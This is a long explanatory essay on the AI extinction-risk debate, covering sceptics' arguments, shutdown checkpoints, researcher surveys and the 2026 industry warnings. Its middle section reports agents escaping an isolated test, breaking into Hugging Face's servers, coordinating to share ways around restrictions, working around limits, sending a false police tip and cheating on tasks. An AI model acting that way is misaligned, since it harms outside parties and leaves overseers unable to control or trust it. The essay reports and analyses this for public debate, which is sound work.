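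Marcus takes the dangers of AI seriously. In 2025 he summed up his reaction to the book as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." A month after the Cooper interview, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his view that AI will cost lives and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he disagreed with Coxon about timing but found Coxon's description of the thinking inside the companies plausible.

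The physical side of his objection is clearest in the Noema essay. Richards and colleagues say that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or altering their environment, and they argue that AI is not in a position to do any of these. People supply its electricity, chips, cables and buildings. Robots are improving much more slowly than software, and before AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the trade that connects them. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

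AI's dependence on human workers is a strong argument against sudden extinction in the next few years. It is weaker as a long-term guarantee, because the dependence ends when automation is complete, and companies have strong incentives to automate whatever they can. People depended on horses for transport until they had engines. And even a machine that needed workers would have a reason only to keep some people alive, not to leave them free, and permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe.

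Marcus's question has the same limit, since he asks only about complete extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of turning against people, and that people then have a 50 per cent chance of failing to switch it off. If it would kill everyone in one such case out of ten, the overall risk of extinction is 2.5 per cent. If it would permanently take control in six out of ten, the risk of that outcome is 15 per cent. Doubts about whether it could kill everyone can therefore greatly reduce the estimated risk of extinction while barely changing the larger risk that it permanently takes control.

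He is still entitled to ask for a mechanism. Russell would reply that a person can be sure of losing to AlphaGo without knowing which moves it will play. But Go has fixed rules and AlphaGo is known to win, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence try to kill eight billion people spread over the planet. RAND researchers who looked for a way to do it concluded that it would be very hard but that they could not rule it out. Their finding gives little support to anyone who is certain that AI will or won't cause extinction.

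### The checkpoints argument

Several sceptics combine these points to argue that people will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Richards and colleagues call such chances checkpoints and list several, from building new data centres to arming autonomous weapons.

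Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints:

- people decide to build it;
- they give up control of the resources it needs;
- they automate the whole economy;
- they give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- they lose the ability to shut it down.

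At each checkpoint people can intervene, so people can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that human choices will decide the outcome, but they doubt that the last four checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed. Such a system could make money on financial markets, win people over, break into computers, and keep copies of itself in many places. Electricity and payment systems might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do enormous damage.

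This reply relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at planning and persuasion. Such a system would unsurprisingly get past barriers that people maintain. The definition does not determine how long people will live with systems that are dangerous but not yet superhuman, and the later checkpoints could still work during that time.

Swoboda and colleagues therefore have a better case against the first checkpoint, which works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. New abilities often surprise a model's own developers, who understand little about how it works inside. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did. Recognising danger has not become easier since then. In 2026 METR and Anthropic could not agree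 on whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold the company had defined for itself.

Having several checkpoints gives less protection if the same cause can make them all fail. If there are five independent checkpoints and each stops a dangerous system 80 per cent of the time, all five fail about 3 times in 10,000. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a frantic race, in which each checkpoint works only 20 per cent of the time, all five fail about 3 times in 100, or a hundred times as often. Most of the danger then comes from the race, so adding a sixth checkpoint would help less than making a race much less likely.

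### What agents did in 2026

These arguments are mostly about machines that do not exist yet. In July 2026 people got some evidence about machines that do.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. For the test, it had relaxed their usual restrictions and placed them in an environment it described as highly isolated. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They apparently targeted it because it held information useful for their task.

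Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports observers' view that this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The immediate consequences were limited, though Booth points out that they could have been much worse if the models had behaved the same way in a hospital or a power grid.

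Some people doubted OpenAI's account. Within a week, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that problems were appearing in it. METR later investigated from outside the company and found that the incident was large. Its figures, reported in *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026), show that more than 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 of them took a direct part in the attack. The agents exchanged over 70,000 files and messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

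*The AI Got out of Control, OpenAI Knew* (Kahan, 2026; title translated), a Hebrew report for ynet, describes a similar, earlier case at OpenAI in which thousands of agents left their test environment and used a German wiki as a message board. For weeks they shared ways around their restrictions and tried to cope with the site's administrator, who kept deleting their messages. OpenAI knew, but the public learned of it only months later.

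Anthropic's Claude also took actions that nobody intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published in October 2026, described such actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for instance, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

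Single incidents cannot show how common such conduct is. The security company Gray Swan came closer to measuring a rate in December 2026, when its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published results from 25 test scenarios, including how often an agent cheated on its task.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
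| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The spread supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. Two of Google's models differ widely, so bad conduct is not an unavoidable result of capability, and developers can presumably reduce it. But if 1,200 agents each had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, about ten would cheat, and in July agents shared what they had found with one another. Gray Swan designed its scenarios as safety tests, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same in ordinary use.

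Together, the incidents are good evidence that present agents exceed their instructions, sometimes in large numbers, and that their developers can be slow to notice. This is roughly what the argument from instrumental goals predicts. The break-in in July was useful for the agents' assigned work, so they didn't need a wish to dominate to carry it out.

These incidents are poor evidence for the rest of the case for extinction. The agents attacked Hugging Face to complete a task that OpenAI had set, and the published accounts describe no aim that outlasted it. Cutting corners to finish a job does not show that a machine would pursue a plan of its own for years. The agents also had nothing like the means to kill everyone. They depended throughout on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off, as Richards and colleagues would expect.

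The July attack does count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. They expected a system to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones, so a badly behaved system would fail its tests and never be deployed. In this case, the company harmed an outsider while testing the system, before it had deployed the system or even decided to.

### Rogue AI or human error

In October 2026 Oren Etzioni debated the incident with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned about AI for years. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the break-out was a case of rogue AI or human error.

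There is a good case that human error caused the incident. OpenAI asked its models to attack things, relaxed their restrictions, and put them in an environment they could escape. By Chua's account, the company also had a warning on 6 July, when it discovered that the agents had gained access they should not have had. That was five days before the agents found a way to attack Hugging Face. On this reading, the incident resembles an industrial accident, and the remedy is better procedures.

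The case for rogue AI starts from the fact that nobody, at OpenAI or elsewhere, chose Hugging Face as a target or asked 700 agents to work together. An ordinary program left connected to the internet by mistake would not look for a company to break into. When the agents lost their means of communicating, they also had another within two days.

Both readings fit the facts, because either sound isolation or well-behaved agents would have prevented the attack. People choose between the two causes partly by which one they think they can fix. Those who expect every future test environment to have some flaw will worry about the agents, while those who expect agents to misbehave occasionally, as most software does, will worry about the environment.

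Calling the incident human error is also less reassuring than it sounds. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so it is enough to work on the failings. They reply that this claim becomes trivial if every harm counts as a human failing once traced back far enough. A takeover by a superintelligence would be human error too, since people would have built it. The danger depends on whether an ordinary error can have extraordinary results. In July, one flaw in a test environment led to a break-in at another company. With more capable agents, the same flaw could do more damage, and people are unlikely to become much more careful in the meantime.

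Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege. Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells tools for overseeing AI, told Ortutay and colleagues that such protection has to be in place before a system starts, like the brakes and seat belts in a car. The principle is sound but hard to carry out, because an agent that can do more is worth more to its owner, who will always have a reason to grant it a little more access. OpenAI had already tried to apply the principle in July, with a test that was supposed to give its agents no access to the outside world.

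## Whether talk of extinction is sensationalism, and what researchers believe

Many people never ask whether AI would stay under control, because they regard the subject as sensationalism. The charge combines three independent claims: that journalists and outsiders are the ones who are afraid while experts know better, that the warnings help AI companies sell their products, and that the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does.

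### Etzioni's poll of 2016

Oren Etzioni thought Nick Bostrom's fears were getting too much attention in the news, and he distrusted the surveys Bostrom cited. In 2016 he ran his own poll, asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title the association gives to distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never.

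Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5 per cent of the fellows had chosen a later date or never, he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and never mentioned danger. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he was unworried, although he is one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI. They pointed out that the same answers would support the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They added that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

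Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. Their own evidence came from a survey that did ask about harm, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The typical respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, and put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most-cited researchers put that chance at 15 per cent or higher. But these figures combine outcomes that are bad on balance with existential catastrophes, so they don't show how many experts feared extinction. Some of the other respondents came from conferences on general AI, whose participants presumably take it more seriously than most.

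In his answer, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an unnamed fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not withdraw his conclusion, but he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Both sides therefore accepted that some of the coverage was sensational, though this did not settle what the experts believed.

### What researchers answer when the question is extinction

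In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely they thought future AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

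The wording of the question affected the answers. AI Impacts asked several versions, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of researchers who put the chance at 10 per cent or more ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent. If 51.4 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, the median answer to that version was at least 10 per cent, which is double the figure usually quoted.

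The form of the answer can matter much more. In a 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5 per cent when people had to answer with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". Few people have practice with tiny probabilities, and on a percentage scale 1 per cent can feel like the smallest number available. AI researchers work with numbers regularly and may be less prone to this, but their 5 per cent is best read as "not negligible" rather than as a measurement.

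The people who answer a survey may also be unrepresentative of the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that such non-replies skewed the results. If 10 per cent of all researchers feared extinction and were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they would make up about 18 per cent of the replies.

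Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked attendees a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The organisers did not claim this was typical, and they listed self-selection first among the likely reasons it differed from the AI Impacts result.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London (UCL), objected to AI Impacts asking researchers for a probability. They argued that this treated researchers as people who can see the future and hid how varied and uncertain their views were. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

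A survey in June and July 2024 went to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, with 4,260 usable replies, and 3,718 people answered the question about their main worry. A researcher sorted those answers by hand. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent, behind hype at 5.1 per cent. Karanam, who spent a summer reading the replies, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she found researchers' concerns far more immediate and down to earth than the headlines suggest.

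The 3.4 per cent figure is a little low as a measure of this kind of worry. In addition, 4 per cent wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2 per cent about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 per cent about safety in general and 1 per cent about people losing their power to act. One answer could be counted under up to three headings, so the five together come to at most 12 per cent.

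Naming a main worry is also different from estimating a probability, so the two results are compatible. Someone who thinks burglary is likelier than fire may name burglary as the main worry and still insure the house against fire. A researcher could likewise put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent in one survey and write "fake news" as the main worry in the other, appearing alarmed in the first and unconcerned in the second.

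One UCL finding does support the sceptics. In the summer of 2024, just over half of the respondents agreed that general AI is inevitable, but only 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Among those who did not think it inevitable, the figure was 1 per cent.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 senior researchers (41% response) | When superintelligence will arrive | 67.5% more than 25 years, 25% never |
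| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 published researchers | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers (7.6% response to the survey) | Their single greatest worry | 3.4% existential risk |

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The article appeared in November, two months after a wave of public warnings. People can want a slowdown because they fear extinction, mass unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result does not replace the 5 per cent figure from 2023, but it does make it harder to claim that only outsiders are uneasy.

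In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Some experts therefore do share the fear, though it would be wrong to say that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe. Half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 5 per cent or lower, and 87 per cent of the UCL team's respondents thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks.

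### Whether the sceptics have read the arguments

Some worried researchers suspect that their colleagues dismiss the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. To test this idea, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published on machine learning, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He asked how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements.

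Of these experts, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, on which much of the case for worrying depends. People who knew the literature better were also less relaxed. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

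Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that variation in one answer is associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, who knew the terms through their work.

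Field's own experiment is some evidence against his explanation. He had each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. The reading took only five minutes, and only 87 people got that far, so a book might have had more effect. But if ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's summary would probably have had some visible effect.

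The answers also suggest that people's views are more mixed than the labels "sceptic" and "worried" imply. In Field's sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and it is probably common to hold both.

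Field got replies from only one in ten of the people he wrote to, and he admits that those already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply.

### The warnings of September 2026

The suspicion that the warnings serve AI companies became much more common in September 2026, when several came from inside the industry within days.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the wave, was a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his complaint that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Coxon also wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.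 His estimate also made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay saying that the industry needed to slow down. According to Veiga's summary in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The next day President Trump played down the need for his administration to hold back AI, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

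Other researchers supported the warnings. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". In October, Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he believed there was about a 50 per cent chance "we all die".

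Employees of leading AI companies had raised the concern before Coxon resigned. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed with it.

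### Whether the warnings are salesmanship

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objected that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number, which seemed to be "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had. Gary Marcus similarly complained that there was no explanation of how AI would cause extinction.

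Ball also thought that alarm could help sell AI, because a technology that might end civilisation must be very powerful. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate for years by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand.

He has a point about the number. Hubinger's estimate is a personal degree of belief, not a frequency, since nobody has a record of many worlds that built superintelligence. Such a number can be reasonable, as Enrico Fermi's 10 per cent for a nuclear chain reaction was, but a listener who doesn't know the reasoning behind it learns mostly about the speaker. The range of estimates confirms this. Field cites Yann LeCun, who puts the chance below 1 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, so at least one of them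 must be badly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Veiga quotes, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

The accusation of salesmanship is weaker, and Ball does not press it far. He believes that Coxon left because he was truly worried, and that Hubinger spoke in good faith. Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. People seldom resign to promote the company they are leaving, so these resignations are good evidence that Coxon and Hinton were sincere, although they could still be mistaken.

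Swoboda and colleagues reply that companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, as tobacco and oil companies did. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted to use fear as advertising would have little reason to suppress such warnings.

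The comparison with tobacco is flawed, however, because causing cancer does not make cigarettes more attractive to buyers, whereas an AI system able to take over the internet would have to be extremely capable, and investors are paying for capability. A chief executive may also gain from a slowdown that binds his rivals too. Amodei's essay could therefore reflect self-interest as easily as fear. Because his company would have reasons to issue such a warning whether or not the danger was real, outsiders should give it less weight than they give to Hinton or Coxon.

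The commercial motive also leaves much of the evidence unexplained. Bostrom and I. J. Good had no AI products to sell when they wrote. More than three-quarters of respondents to the UCL survey worked at universities or research organisations, and Karanam reports that those in industry were no more likely than academics to name existential risk as their main worry.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

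Ball lists the problems he would rather see in the news, including fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse and deepfakes that undermine elections. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the UCL survey and thinks that claims about extinction may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint. It added that talk of doom encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion.

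In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three online experiments in *PNAS*, with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured how much people worried about different harms. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Whatever headlines they had read, people worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

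Survey evidence from outside the laboratory fits this result. Britain's statistics office asked the public about AI in the second half of 2023, soon after the Statement on AI Risk had made extinction front-page news. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the harms people chose most often were disinformation, the use of their data without consent, and cybercrime.

However, a person can add a new fear without giving up an old one, while a ministry with twenty AI specialists that assigns five of them to superintelligence has only fifteen left for fraud. An experiment on attitudes cannot show how governments divide their money or how parliaments divide their time. Settling that question would require following budgets and bills over time. A few minutes of reading headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of hearing the same message for years.

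Swoboda and colleagues looked for effects of that kind and found little sign of them. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Talk of extinction did not appear to crowd out present concerns in American policy, either. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

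A handful of laws from one country can show that lawmakers still dealt with present harms, but not that they did as much as they otherwise would have. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is no reason to reject the argument, but readers who distrust company researchers because of their interests should note it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that efforts to address present harms and existential risk may compete to some extent. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do a great deal for fairness but nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

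Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, go further and say that safety is "in no way an either-or issue". That is too optimistic, since a research grant spent on one project can't fund its rival, but much of the work does serve both purposes. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would help a regulator find both a discriminatory hiring program and an agent that escapes from its test environment.

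### Why computer scientists in particular

Even if many AI researchers take the risk seriously, many others dismiss it, though they understand the technology better than almost anyone. Experience is part of the explanation. Older researchers such as Alan Bundy had watched earlier waves of excitement about AI end in disappointment, and in 2009 a panel of the field's own association was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about losing control of AI on a large scale. Someone who has seen the same prediction fail several times has good reason to discount it, although those failures are weaker evidence about a new method than about the old ones.

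Daily work has a similar effect. People who build AI systems spend much of their time on errors, such as a program that worked yesterday but fails today, or a model that confidently gives a wrong answer. One respondent to the UCL survey was most worried that people fail to see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

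Field describes this disagreement using the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. Engineers reason from current systems and expect future problems to be similar but somewhat worse. People who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and ask what would have to be true of them, even if no current machine resembles them. Consistent with this distinction, Field found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The engineering approach works well while progress is steady, but it worked badly for people who tried in 2019 to predict what language models would do by 2026.

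Yampolskiy offers a less flattering explanation. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the sceptics into types:

- people with no training in AI safety, such as psychologists and web developers;
- "wrong experts", who know how to build AI but have not studied its safety;
- professional sceptics, who doubt unusual claims by habit;
- people who have not read the literature;
- people who have met only weak versions of the arguments;
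- people with a conflict of interest or a bias.

The last group interests him most. Researchers depend on AI for their salaries, grants, shares and reputations, and governments may restrict AI if it is dangerous. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair, who said it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Pride may matter too, because a machine that thinks better than people threatens the self-respect of those who think for a living.

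The list is useful but one-sided, because it omits sceptics who have read the books, understood them and found the argument weak, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor evidently have. Yampolskiy also compares the sceptics to people who deny climate change and appeals to a consensus among AI safety researchers. People mostly enter that field because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is not very surprising. Climate scientists can point to measured temperatures, and Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent machines is weaker.

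His point about the wrong experts is better. He writes that somebody who knows everything about cement does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. Building a language model likewise teaches a person a lot about training but very little about how armies, markets or governments respond to a new technology.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, uses almost the same argument against those who predict extinction. He thinks computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political effects, because they concentrate on how it works and are overwhelmed by its success. In his view, the ones who predict extinction neglect the laws, institutions and physical limits that would constrain any machine. If Mueller is right, neither Hinton's Nobel Prize nor Andrew Ng's experience at Google and Baidu is much reason to trust their views on this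 subject.

Judging the risk of extinction requires several kinds of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers are the best judges of what present systems can do and how quickly they are improving. The people best placed to say whether a trained system would hide its goals are those who run experiments on that question. Economists and historians know more about how fast companies adopt new tools, and specialists at RAND have examined how a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill everybody. No single profession covers all of this, which is a reason to distrust any poll that presents one of them as "the people who should really know".

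Having a motive for an argument also doesn't make the argument wrong. An AI engineer has a financial reason to think the technology is safe, and a safety researcher has one to think it is dangerous, because the job depends on the danger. Either can hold a correct view for bad reasons or a mistaken one for good reasons. Etzioni's claim about specialist work went out of date because the systems changed, regardless of what he stood to gain from it.
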